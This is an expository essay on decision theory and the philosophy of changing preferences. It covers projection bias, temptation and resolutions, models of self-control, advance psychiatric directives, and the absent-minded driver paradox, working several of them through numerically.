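The distinction also matters when groups plan together. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* argues that a group's preferences can't be stationary if no single member dictates them, but they can still be time-consistent if the group gives up time invariance. The group would then have to keep the weights it first gave to particular dates instead of recalculating them from the present each year.

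### Hungry when eating, hungry when choosing

Hunger can affect a choice in two ways, and the readings differ over which is at work. First, how much someone enjoys a snack depends on how hungry she is when she eats it. One utility function *u*(*c*, *s*) can describe this, where *c* is the snack and *s* is her state at the time. If two selves share this function and agree about how hungry she will be next Thursday afternoon, they agree about what she should eat then.

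On this view, she should aim to satisfy the tastes she will have when she eats, as Read and van Leeuwen assume. But she may imagine that her future tastes will be too much like her present ones, a mistake known as projection bias. A model that Krügel and Uhl describe gives her prediction as

(1 − *α*)*u*(*c*, *s*₂) + *αu*(*c*, *s*₁)

Here *s*₁ is her state now, *s*₂ is her state when she will eat, and *α* measures the size of her mistake. Suppose chocolate is 4 better than an apple for her when she is hungry and 6 worse when she is full. If *α* is 0.5 and she has just had lunch, she predicts that chocolate will be 1 worse on a hungry afternoon, because 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. She orders an apple, then changes her mind when the afternoon comes because her forecast was wrong, even though her values are the same.

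Krügel and Uhl think the same behaviour could have a different cause. A second woman may know after lunch that she will want chocolate later, but order the apple because she disapproves of eating chocolate. Once she is hungry, she no longer disapproves. Either way, she will be hungry when she eats, but her ranking of the snacks depends on whether she is hungry when she judges them. Telling both women how much they will enjoy the chocolate would correct the first woman's mistake but would not change the second woman's order.

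An experiment with smokers by Sayette and colleagues offers some evidence of disapproval. Participants said how much money they would need to delay a cigarette by five minutes in a later session, after at least 12 hours without nicotine. Those who had recently smoked asked for less than those already craving a cigarette, and raised their price more in the later session. Sayette and colleagues concluded that the recent smokers had underestimated how much they would value smoking. But the recent smokers' predictions of how strong their urge would be were not significantly less accurate than the craving smokers', so Krügel and Uhl suggest that they may have understood the craving and disagreed with it. This is only suggestive, because someone can predict an urge correctly and still misjudge how much she would pay to satisfy it.

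Krügel and Uhl also doubt that people keep making the same wrong forecast in familiar situations. People who order winter clothing on very cold days are more likely to return it, but someone who has done this several times should begin to notice. In their own experiment on getting up early, they found that rested and unrested selves disagreed about the value of early-morning sleep, and that the passage of time alone couldn't explain the disagreement. The student with the alarm clock may have the same conflict.

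The choice of explanation affects which self an adviser sides with. Economists who diagnose present bias usually favour the self who plans, while those who diagnose projection bias favour the self who eats. Krügel and Uhl warn that this lets an adviser justify almost any intervention by choosing a suitable diagnosis. They would rather treat such cases as conflicts between selves, neither of which has the true preferences. That is too cautious if someone has only made a bad forecast, because she would welcome the correction.

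### Separating discounting from changing tastes

When a person's choices change, she may be discounting the future differently or valuing the outcomes themselves differently. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, proposes a way to tell these apart. In his model, a person choosing at date *a* uses the utility function *u*ₐ that she has at that date. An outcome *c* that lasts from date *s* to date *t* contributes

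*u*ₐ(*c*) × [*D*(*s* − *a*) − *D*(*t* − *a*)]

to the value of a plan, where *D* starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the delay grows. The expression in brackets is the weight of the period, and doesn't depend on her tastes. To measure it, an experimenter can offer her something she currently likes and ask during which of two periods she would rather have it.

Suppose someone loves jazz at 30 and opera at 50. At 30 she is indifferent between a year of free jazz tickets starting now and 15 months of them starting in a year. At 50 she would give the same answer about opera tickets. Her tastes have changed, but nothing in these answers suggests that her discounting has. She could discount at a constant rate all her life and still want to undo her earlier plans, as the Russian nobleman might.

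Webb is mainly interested in governments, which often keep the same discount rates when politicians with different values take office, but his model also bears on Halevy's results. If the model is right, time invariance holds only if utility stays the same. At the start of Halevy's first experiment, students asked for an average of $103.68 to wait a week instead of taking $100. Four weeks later, they asked for $104.92. On Webb's model, this suggests that their utility had changed. But different tastes or having less money could have caused that change, so the model doesn't separate a change of values from a change of circumstances.

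### Demand for commitment

The snack eaters could not make their first choice binding. Krügel and Uhl think this was a serious omission, because someone who disapproved of her later tastes might have done so. People who just don't yet know what they will want have no reason to pay for fewer options, and Strack and Taubinsky accept that a consistent person in their model would not take up a commitment contract.

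In practice, take-up is less conclusive, because people sometimes accept offers of commitment by mistake. Many others decline them. Halevy cites studies in which 35 per cent of people took up a pay scheme with a commitment and 11 per cent took up a savings account designed to help them stop smoking.

Refusing to commit to a choice in advance doesn't show that someone agrees with her later self. Suppose a woman thinks in advance that an apple will be better by 1 on nine days in ten, but that on the tenth she will have missed lunch and chocolate will be better by 20. She knows that she will choose the chocolate every day when the time comes. Binding herself to the apple would gain her an average of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 a day and lose her an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so she refuses, although she disagrees with her later self on nine days in ten.

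Take-up of commitment also doesn't measure the strength of the conflict very well. In Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment, people with lower estimates of *β* tended to want commitment more, which suggests that some of the differences in estimated *β* were real. But Strack and Taubinsky find that adding information about demand for commitment doesn't narrow the range of possible estimates much.

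Demand for commitment also doesn't settle which reading is right. The hitchhiker would commit to paying, even though his values never change. His reason doesn't apply to the snacks, since nobody rewards people for intending to eat an apple. But someone might still commit to the apple because she expects to forget, when she is hungry, that chocolate spoils her dinner. To find out whether her values had changed, an experimenter would have to remind her of this and see whether she still wanted the chocolate.

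## Temptation and binding oneself in advance

Many people give in to temptation without having forgotten anything. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who has worked all morning and at 1:00 would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that he will regret it as soon as he logs off. If he does log on, he ranks the outcomes like this:

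| Time | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | five minutes > not logging on > thirty minutes |
| 1:05 | thirty minutes > five minutes > not logging on |
| 1:31 | five minutes > not logging on > thirty minutes |

If he never logs on, he keeps the first ranking throughout.

At 1:05 he knows nothing important that he didn't know at 1:00, and he can still choose between five minutes and thirty. The same-evidence test therefore implies that his values have changed, and that they have changed back by 1:31. This holds even though the change is brief and he foresees and regrets it.

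But the table assumes that at 1:05 he ranks thirty minutes first. He may instead still think five minutes would be best and stay online anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement. It would be a lapse rather than a change of values.

If he plans around the temptation, he won't log on at all. That avoids the outcome he likes least at 1:00, but at every time in the table he would rather have five minutes than none. At 12:59 he could install an app that logs him off after five minutes, which is worthwhile if the app is cheap enough. He could also simply resolve to log off. Pettigrew worries that if people were required to keep such resolutions, someone could plan her whole life and never again be allowed to act on a new preference.

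One defence of the resolution is that his preference at 1:05 for staying online doesn't come from his "true self". On this view, his values never change: he wants five minutes throughout, but a baser urge keeps him online, and he is irrational to give in to it. Pettigrew observes that people are more willing to side with the earlier preferences here than when someone adopts a child and comes to care more about family life than about his friends. One difference is that the parent's new preferences last, but how long a preference lasts doesn't settle whether it is someone's own.

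We could also ask which preferences he would prefer to have. If at 1:05 he wishes he didn't want to stay, he has some reason to discount the urge. Pettigrew points out that these second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones, and that it isn't obvious why they should take priority when they stay the same.

### A shift in judgement

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that people who give in to temptation have often changed their minds about what is best. His *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia. Someone who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to is akratic when he eats a steak, but Holton wouldn't call him weak-willed. Weakness of will, in his view, is unreasonably revising a resolution, which is an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires he expects to have later. So the man online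 can be weak-willed at 1:05 even if he is doing what he now thinks best.

According to a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton believes addiction typically works differently. People with an addiction often take the drug while still judging that they shouldn't, which makes them both weak-willed and akratic.

Holton's evidence for the shift in judgement includes a study by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, in which children could have one sweet immediately or wait for one they liked more. When the two were close in value, strongly tempted children tended to lower their opinion of the sweet they had originally preferred. Holton adds that when the rewards are similar in value, thinking about the benefits of holding out makes people more likely to give in, because the temptation makes those benefits seem smaller. When the reward for waiting is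 much larger, thinking about it seems to strengthen their resolve.

These findings suggest that temptation can change how someone ranks the options. They don't show the new ranking is a mistake, since a child might really come to like the other sweet more. Holton's description of temptation as corrupting judgement goes beyond what the study found. It fits best when the tempted person would reject their own reasoning once calm, as the man does at 1:31.

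In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could get one cookie by ringing a bell, or two by waiting for an adult to come in. Children who could see the reward for waiting did far worse, though Mischel had expected seeing it to help, and seeing the single cookie was just as bad. The children who waited successfully often covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies led children to reconsider their decision to wait. It could also have made them want a cookie more, and he acknowledges that the psychological evidence is open to other interpretations.

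He advises the tempted person not to reconsider. The man online can remind himself at 1:05 that he resolved to log off, and even why, without reopening the question. If he does reopen it, the urge to stay online will probably influence his answer.

This advice avoids a problem about how a resolution could give someone a reason to act. Holton imagines a young, healthy smoker who would do well to give up soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. If she has resolved to give up today, she seems to have a reason to skip this morning's cigarette that she wouldn't have if she had resolved to give up next week. But people can't normally create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Holton answers that the resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider. Once she has reconsidered, the resolution is only one consideration among many and may not be enough to make her refuse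 the cigarette.

Holton treats the toxin puzzle in the same way. If the woman who has the million dollars reconsiders her intention to drink, she should abandon it. He is less sure whether she should reconsider, because she already has the money, but her intention was meant to overcome exactly this desire to avoid illness. He also accepts that people should break some resolutions. Someone who resolves, just out of curiosity, to go without water for two days would be stubborn to carry on if her thirst became much worse than she had imagined.

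In his later account, a resolution is a pair of intentions: one to do something, and a second-order intention not to let temptation change the first. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman objects that temptation can affect the second intention as easily as the first. If the man can come to think that thirty minutes online would be best, he can also come to think that this would be a good time to reconsider.

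Sun (2023) gives resolutions more force in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, arguing that making one creates an additional reason to act, much as making a promise does, and that this reason can survive a change in the person's judgement. The man would then have a reason to log off even after reconsidering. But if he could cancel that reason at will, he could release himself from the resolution at 1:05, as critics of Gauthier say the hitchhiker can.

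### Regret and governing oneself over time

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) discusses someone who expects to be tempted to drink heavily at a party. In the morning she resolves to have only one drink. At the party she will think that drinking more would be better, but if she does, she will regret it afterwards. Bratman asks how she could be in charge of her own conduct throughout. If she sticks to one drink, she acts against her judgement at the time, and if she drinks more, she abandons the plan that connects her decisions over the day.

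She could try to correct her judgement at the party by treating her earlier and later opinions as evidence against it. Bratman doubts that this will help. At the party she thinks those opinions are mistaken, so she has no obvious reason to give them any weight.

Bratman has often appealed to the regret a person expects to feel, and his *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) defends a role for it even when she has no relevant new information. But regret isn't always a good guide. The man at 1:31 has work to do and is no longer enjoying himself, so he may undervalue the half hour he has just had. Bratman accepts this, so he doesn't require people always to avoid regret.

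According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests in some of his later work that rationality may put pressure on the person to change her current preferences, so that she needn't act against them. In his 2017 account, this depends on whether she cares about governing her own life over time. If she does, she has a reason to stick to one drink that she left out of her first judgement at the party. If this matters enough to her, she will conclude that one drink is better after all, and she will then be acting on both her plan and her present judgement.

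On Bratman's account, her ranking changes under temptation and then changes back while the temptation is still there. He accepts that someone who cares only a little about governing her life over time, or who cares much more about something else at the party, may have most reason to drink. His argument therefore can't prove to a determined drinker that she is making a mistake.

Bratman suggests that when the woman sticks to her plans, she values something closer to acting together with other people than to mere tidiness, which would be an odd reason to stick to them. When two people paint a house together, each intends that both will do their part and tries to make their efforts fit. Similarly, the woman counts on her evening decision when she plans in the morning, and she builds on her morning decision if she keeps to the plan in the evening. Bratman doesn't think she is literally several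 agents, and he rejects the idea that her morning self bargains with her evening self, because the morning self won't be around to respond if the evening self breaks the bargain.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter this much. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. No single extra second online will prevent her from finishing the memo, but if she stays long enough, she won't finish. She needs to stop before it is too late, even though another second would be better than stopping, but she doesn't need to choose the moment in advance.

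This problem can arise even if her values never change. At every moment, she would rather browse for one more second, but she would also rather finish the memo than spend the afternoon online. If the man on social media is like her, he has no special reason to log off at exactly 1:05, and at 1:31 he regrets not having stopped in time.

### The self as a team

Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, takes the comparison with a group further. Decision theorists usually treat a person facing a series of choices as separate agents, each asking "What should I do now?" Gold thinks a person can also ask what she should do as someone who exists over time.

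She compares the problem of self-control to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a smoker gets 3 units of pleasure from each day's cigarette, and each cigarette makes her old age worse by 10. With invented numbers again, let her give everything after today one-fifth of its full weight. Today's cigarette is worth 3 to her and costs her only 2, so she smokes it, and she will reason in the same way every day. Over the next hundred days, her options look like this today:

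| Plan | Pleasure | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke today, then give up | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Give up today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoke every day | 62.4 | 200 | −137.6 |

A smoker would most like to smoke today and quit tomorrow. But tomorrow she will want to put off quitting for another day. So she smokes every day, although on the first day she would much rather have quit at once than never quit.

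Gold proposes that a smoker could reason as part of a team made up of her present and later selves. She would work out which combination of actions is best for the team, then do her part in it. She would refuse a cigarette because not smoking is part of the best plan for her life, rather than predict what her later selves will do and choose whatever suits her best today. This is different from caring more about her later selves, which might also solve the problem.

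On this view, temptation changes how the smoker frames her decision. Someone who reads Greek can see Ο, Δ and χ as letters or as shapes, and while reading she probably won't think of them as shapes, though she knows they are. Similarly, the smoker knows she will still exist in thirty years, but she may not think of the next cigarette as a decision for the person who lives through all those years. Her ranking as a person over time can stay the same while she acts on the ranking of a momentary self.

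Temptation complicates the same-evidence test because a tempted smoker may have all the information she had when she made her plan but not be using it. If reminding her to think about her life as a whole makes her put the cigarette down, it is misleading to say that her values had changed. If she does think about it and still wants to smoke, she really disagrees with her earlier self.

Gold cites Dan Bartels and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to wait for larger rewards if they felt more connected to their future selves. Making people feel more connected also made them more patient. This fits her theory, but she notes that feeling connected isn't the same as reasoning as a team, and the feeling may only have made people more generous towards their later selves.

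Gold also points to borderline personality disorder, in which people often have both an unstable sense of self and serious difficulty controlling impulses. Her theory would explain why these go together. However, doctors use both traits to diagnose the disorder, so to some extent they are bound to occur together in people with the diagnosis. Gold calls for more research to distinguish her theory from others.

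To apply her theory to the man on social media, we need to know his team's goals. The team should rank five minutes online above not logging on, because he prefers it at all three times in the table. But he prefers five minutes to thirty at 1:00 and 1:31, and thirty to five at 1:05. This disagreement has to be settled before we can work out his part in the team's plan at 1:05. Gold says the relation between a team's goals and its members' preferences is complex, and she allows that the best plan for a whole life may include an occasional lapse.

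He also needs a reason to think as a member of the team at all. He can reason correctly either way, concluding that he should stay if he reasons as a momentary self and that he should log off if he reasons as a team member. Gold thinks people usually have an implicit commitment to themselves as persons over time. That is plausible, but someone who lacked it wouldn't have made an error in reasoning.

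### One ranking that includes temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer explain why people bind themselves without supposing that their values change at all. In their model of self-control, a person chooses a menu first and then something from it. If *u* measures how good an option is apart from temptation and *v* how tempting it is, the value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*)

where each maximum is taken over everything on the menu. She picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The more tempting the best thing she turns down, the more it costs her to resist.

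Suppose a salad has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and a burger has *u* = 0 and *v* = 4.

| Menu | max(*u* + *v*) | max(*v*) | Value | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 | Salad |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 1 | Salad |
| Burger only | 4 | 4 | 0 | Burger |

She eats the salad whether or not the burger is on the menu, but resisting the burger takes away 4 units of value. She would therefore give up to 4 units to eat somewhere that doesn't serve burgers. If the burger's *v* were 6, she would eat it whenever she could, because 6 is more than 5. The menu with both would then be worth 6 − 6 = 0, the same as the menu with only the burger.

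A person without temptations is never worse off with a longer menu, because she can ignore the options she doesn't want. The woman in the table is worse off with the longer menu, so she has a reason to bind herself even though her ranking of meals and menus stays the same.

Gul and Pesendorfer apply this idea to someone choosing between savings she can withdraw at any time and savings she can't touch until later. If she chooses the locked savings, the usual explanation is that her later self would rather spend the money. On their interpretation, she has one ranking at every date:

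locked savings and low spending > accessible savings and high spending > accessible savings and low spending

When a saver can access her savings, she spends the money because resisting would be too unpleasant. She chooses a locked account to avoid having to resist. Her behaviour fits both this explanation, in which her values stay the same, and one in which her values change.

The man on social media could have a similar ranking throughout the afternoon. He might prefer five minutes with the app to thirty minutes without it, and prefer both to five minutes without it. If he hasn't installed the app, it makes sense for him to stay online at 1:05, because logging off would take more effort than it is worth. He isn't weak-willed or mistaken in staying online. If he made an error, it was not installing the app.

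This removes the conflict between his selves if the complete histories they rank include the options he had to resist. But some of the conflict reappears within each moment. A high *v* makes the burger harder to refuse, yet a burger eaten alone is worth nothing to her in this example, so *v* doesn't just measure how much she enjoys it. The model includes the strength of the temptation but not the reason something she doesn't value should be so hard to resist, which Holton and Gold are trying to explain.

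The man's feelings afterwards could help decide between the interpretations. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right about him, at 1:31 he should wish he had installed the app, but not that he had logged off by an effort of will. Pettigrew's character does wish he had logged off at 1:05. It would also help to ask the man at 1:05 whether he would be glad if the app cut him off. Someone with a single ranking would say yes, while someone whose values had changed would be glad he hadn't installed it. His choices at 1:05 can't reveal this, because it is too late to install the app in advance.

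### Refusing treatment that one asked for

Binding oneself is much more serious when other people have to use force. During an episode of mania or depression, a person with bipolar disorder may refuse treatment that she would want when well. In a self-binding directive, written while she is well, she asks her doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses, much as Odysseus told his crew to keep him tied to the mast even if he begged to be released.

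Whether her doctors should follow the directive depends partly on why she refuses. Imagine two women who spend their savings during manic episodes. The first wants financial security even during an episode, but she believes then that she isn't ill and that her new business can't fail. When she is well, she knows that neither is true. The case for overriding her is strongest here, because her refusal rests on false beliefs and the directive protects something she still cares about. If she keeps refusing after being told the truth, that doesn't show that her values have changed, because the illness may be stopping her from taking in the facts.

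The second woman knows she is ill and will lose the money. During an episode she says the energy and excitement are worth it, and when she is well she disagrees. If she understands her situation as well as she did when she signed, her values during the episode differ from those she held then, and the directive imposes the earlier values on her. In this respect she is like the nobleman at 60, who no longer wants to give away his land. Anyone who thinks the earlier values should take priority has to explain why.

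One possible reason is that her earlier values will return. After the episode she may thank her doctors, as Odysseus presumably thanked his crew, whereas the nobleman never becomes a socialist again. Bratman's appeal to regret also supports this reason. But her gratitude is weaker evidence than it seems, because the treatment helps bring back the self who approves of it. During the episode, she might be just as grateful to doctors who left her alone. The fact that she spends more of her life well than ill doesn't settle the matter either, since someone who was ill for most of her life might have equally good reasons for wanting treatment.

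On Holton's account, her directive could bind her from outside once her judgement has shifted too far for a resolution to work. If Gul and Pesendorfer's interpretation fits her, she would still be glad during the episode that she had signed, even while refusing the treatment, and overriding her would not set one self's values against another's. A defender of the true-self approach would say that the refusal comes from the illness. That claim is more convincing for the first woman than for the second, and it needs evidence beyond the refusal itself.

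Even a justified directive has the drawback that other people are in control while it is carried out. Bratman says that Ulysses manages himself successfully by having himself tied to the mast, but doesn't govern himself while the Sirens are singing. The same would be true of a woman who had arranged in advance for doctors to treat her by force. A supporter of directives can reply that she would otherwise have lost more to the illness, such as her savings, her job or her marriage.

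The later self may also know something that the earlier one didn't. Suppose the woman refuses a drug because it has recently started to damage her kidneys. If she would not have asked for the drug had she foreseen the damage, following her directive would defeat its purpose, even if the illness has impaired her judgement. Similarly, Holton's person without water found out only later how bad her thirst would be.

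The woman can make these cases easier to tell apart by giving her reasons in the directive. She could list the false beliefs she usually has during an episode, the losses she most wants to avoid, and the new information that should make her doctors reconsider. If she expects to value the excitement of mania when she is ill, she could say so and explain why she wants treatment anyway. Her doctors would then know that she had considered her later self's point of view, though she would still have decided without that self's agreement.

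## The absent-minded driver

A plan can also look wrong to someone who feels no temptation and has learned nothing new. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. He lives off the second exit of the highway, and getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he can't turn back and will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in the bar.

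### The plan made in the bar

Because the driver can't tell the exits apart, he can't plan to continue at the first and leave at the second. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by tossing a coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time and to the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25.

Suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his expected payoff is

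4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

His average payoff is highest when its slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero. He should therefore continue with probability 2/3, which gives him 4/3 on average. He could do this by rolling a die at each exit and leaving on a one or a two.

### Thinking again at an exit

On nine typical trips under this plan, the driver reaches the first exit all nine times and leaves there on three. On the other six he reaches the second exit, where he leaves on two and continues on four. Nine of the 15 exits he sees are first exits, so when he sees an exit, he thinks the probability that it is the first is 3/5.

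Now he considers using a new probability *q* of continuing for the rest of the trip. If he is at the first exit, this is worth 4*q* − 3*q*². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. On average he expects

3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*) = 1.6 + 1.2*q* − 1.8*q*²

This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it is 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 would give him 1.6, so he wants to leave more often than he planned.

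But if he continues with probability 1/3 from the start, the trip is worth only 1 on average, no more than driving straight to the motel. If he expected to change his mind like this, he would gladly commit to 2/3 while still in the bar. He would also want to revise a plan of 1/3. On reaching an exit, he would think it was the first with probability 3/4, and would then prefer to continue with probability 1/2. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 on average.

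Piccione and Rubinstein stress that the driver's time inconsistency doesn't have the usual causes, a change in tastes or in information about what chance has done. He always prefers home to the motel and the motel to the disastrous area, and he knew from the start that he would reach an exit. If someone told him which exit he was at, he would agree with his earlier self about what to do there, so his values haven't changed.

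Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless his information or preferences change. The second is that he should always do what has the highest expected payoff given his present beliefs.

### Controlling one exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, so he should treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. If he would continue there with probability 2/3, his options now are worth

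- leaving: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continuing: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Any mixture of the two is also worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

This agrees with the calculation in the bar because both weigh the same two effects of making him slightly more likely to continue. At the first exit, continuing is worth 4 − 3*p* more than leaving. At the second, it is worth 3 less, but he gets there only with probability *p*. The effects sum to 4 − 3*p* − 3*p*, or 4 − 6*p*, the slope he set to zero in the bar. At an exit, his odds of being at the first rather than the second are 1 to *p*, so he gives the two effects the same relative weights.

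The calculation that led him to 1/3 counts the effect at the second exit twice, once when he imagines being at the first exit and changing what he will do later, and again when he imagines already being at the second exit. The slope is then 4 − 9*p*, which is zero at 4/9.

Even on Aumann, Hart and Perry's account, the driver's estimate of the trip rises from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 at an exit. He sees two exits on every trip that continues past the first, so those trips count for more when he averages over the exits he sees. Their paper *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) shows that such a change in belief needn't upset a plan. A passenger with no control over the car can't tell the exits apart, and the car continues with probability 1/2 at each. Before the trip, he thinks the chance of passing both exits is 1/4. At an exit he thinks it is 1/3, although he always knew that he would reach one.

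The driver can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. It loses $5 on average if he buys it before setting off, but at an exit he expects it to gain about $3.33. He should buy one at every exit and none beforehand. He can work out this plan before the trip and will still agree with it at the exits.

### How far his choice reaches

At the bar, the driver's choice settled what he would do at both exits. Once he reaches an exit, whether his plan really conflicts with what he now prefers depends on what his choice there can still affect. If he controls only that exit, he can keep to the plan of continuing with probability 2/3 without thinking he could do better. If he can also change his later choice, he has a reason to reject the plan.

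The first possibility is easy to imagine under an older interpretation of such problems, which Piccione and Rubinstein take from a 1957 paper by Isbell. In this interpretation, an organisation sends the same instructions to several agents who share its interests. Here the agents could be two employees, one at each exit, who each roll a die to decide whether the car should continue. An employee who ignores his die does not change the other's decision, so Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation is the right one for him.

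In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver with more control. A computer program chooses for him at each exit, and he can either accept its choice or switch to a program that continues with some other fixed probability from then on. If the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3, switching seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

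This assumes that he would have kept the original program at any earlier exit. But if he would always switch when asked, he would switch at the first exit, and the new program would run without asking him again. So if he were asked, he would know that he was at the first exit, where 2/3 is better than 1/3. He has a reason to switch only if he thinks he wouldn't have switched before.

The control he needs is also unusual, because changing his plan has to affect his choice at the next exit without reminding him of anything. If he remembered the change, he would know he had already passed an exit, and he could leave and go home. An ordinary driver with a die doesn't have this kind of control, which is a good reason to prefer Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation in his case.

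Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless object to treating Aumann, Hart and Perry's assumption as the only correct one. They ask why a driver who changes his mind at one exit shouldn't expect to do the same at the next, where he will be in exactly the same situation. Aumann, Hart and Perry agree that any reasoning that is right at one exit must be right at the other, but they deny that this lets the driver control his choice at both.

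But if he can infer from his present choice what he would do at the next exit, he can also infer what he did at any exit he has already passed. A higher probability of continuing, *p*, then makes it more likely that he is at the second exit now. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which discusses the economists' paper of the same name, calculates that the driver's expected payoff at an exit is then (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. The commenter explains that this is the wrong quantity to maximise because it counts the payoff twice on trips where he reaches both exits. Counting each trip once gives 4*p* − 3*p*² again.

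| What the driver thinks his choice settles | Probability of continuing | Average value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| This exit only | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| This exit and any later one | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Every exit, averaging over exits seen | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Every exit, counting each trip once | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Dai asks why the driver shouldn't work out the best plan again at each exit and carry it out, as an updateless agent would.

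### Problems for the one-exit reply

If leaving and continuing are both worth 1.6, the driver has no reason either to depart from his plan or to follow it. *absent minded driver dilemma*, an entry on LessWrong, asks how he gets from this indifference to continuing with probability 2/3. If he took his indifference as permission to leave at every exit, he would end up in the disastrous area every time. He could follow the plan because he has already made it and nothing is wrong with it, as Bratman would recommend. But that reason comes from having a plan, not from the calculation at the exit.

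The reply also works only if he can randomise. If he can't, his best plan is to continue at both exits, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1, so he wants to leave, even if his choice applies only to this exit. But if he would leave at every exit, he must be at the first one. In that case he should continue, since he would then leave at the second exit and get home.

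Neither plan passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test. If the driver assumes his choice settles both exits, continuing gives him 1 and leaving gives him 0. But assuming that he controls only one exit, which removed the conflict when he had a die, now creates one. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox appears at full strength in this version, and they see no reason to assume that a rational person must be able to randomise.

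Another difficulty is that the probability of 3/5 depends on counting exits. The driver could instead start with the probability of each kind of trip and divide it equally among the exits he sees on that trip. Under his plan, he leaves at the first exit on a third of his trips and sees both exits on the rest, so the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. If he would still continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving now is worth about 1.33 and continuing about 1.67. He would therefore want to abandon the plan and continue for certain, even though he controls only his choice at the current exit.

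Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of forming beliefs reasonable, but show that dividing up trips can lose someone money. In a version of their example, a coin toss sends a driver down a road with either one exit or two, and he drives past every exit without being able to tell them apart. At each exit, he can accept a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the one-exit road and costs him $1 otherwise. If he divides up trips, he thinks each road is equally likely, so he always accepts. Half the time he gains $1.10, but the other half he bets twice and loses $2. This somewhat supports counting exits, at least when the driver has to decide at each one. People who don't know which of several copies they are face a similar choice between ways of counting.

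Someone who treats his other choices as fixed can also stick with a bad plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example of someone who forgets his first move before making his second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 for anything else. If he expects to go left on the other occasion, he does best to go left now, so the plan of going left both times passes the test even though going right both times would get him more.

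Researchers have still found the test useful. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the best plan can be very hard to compute when a player forgets things, so it studies how to find plans that pass tests of this kind. The best plan always passes the two versions of the test it covers. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) finds a similar agreement between planning and acting in a bargaining model, and uses it to work out what a forgetful bargainer will do without specifying what she believes about the date.

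The agreement can break down if the driver is confused in a different way. Piccione and Rubinstein mention someone who recognises the first exit when he is there but can't tell at the second exit which one he has reached. In the usual model, a driver who can't tell at the second exit which one he has reached can't tell at the first exit either. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the general assumption behind this and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test at the time of action.

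### What Piccione and Rubinstein conclude

Piccione and Rubinstein say that a driver who can commit in advance should obviously commit to the plan that is best from the bar. They are less sure how he should reason at an exit if he hasn't committed. In their original paper, they show that the best plan is consistent if he is treated as separate selves, each of whom takes the others' choices as given. They regard this as an extra assumption about how people reason, which has some intuitive appeal but isn't necessarily right in every case.

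They also consider giving up the rule that he should maximise expected payoff at the exit. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, a person is uncertain about states of the world that don't depend on what he does. "I am at the second exit" isn't a state of this kind, because he can be there only if he continued at the first. On this view, the driver's beliefs about where he is may be reasonable but still not a suitable basis for choosing again.

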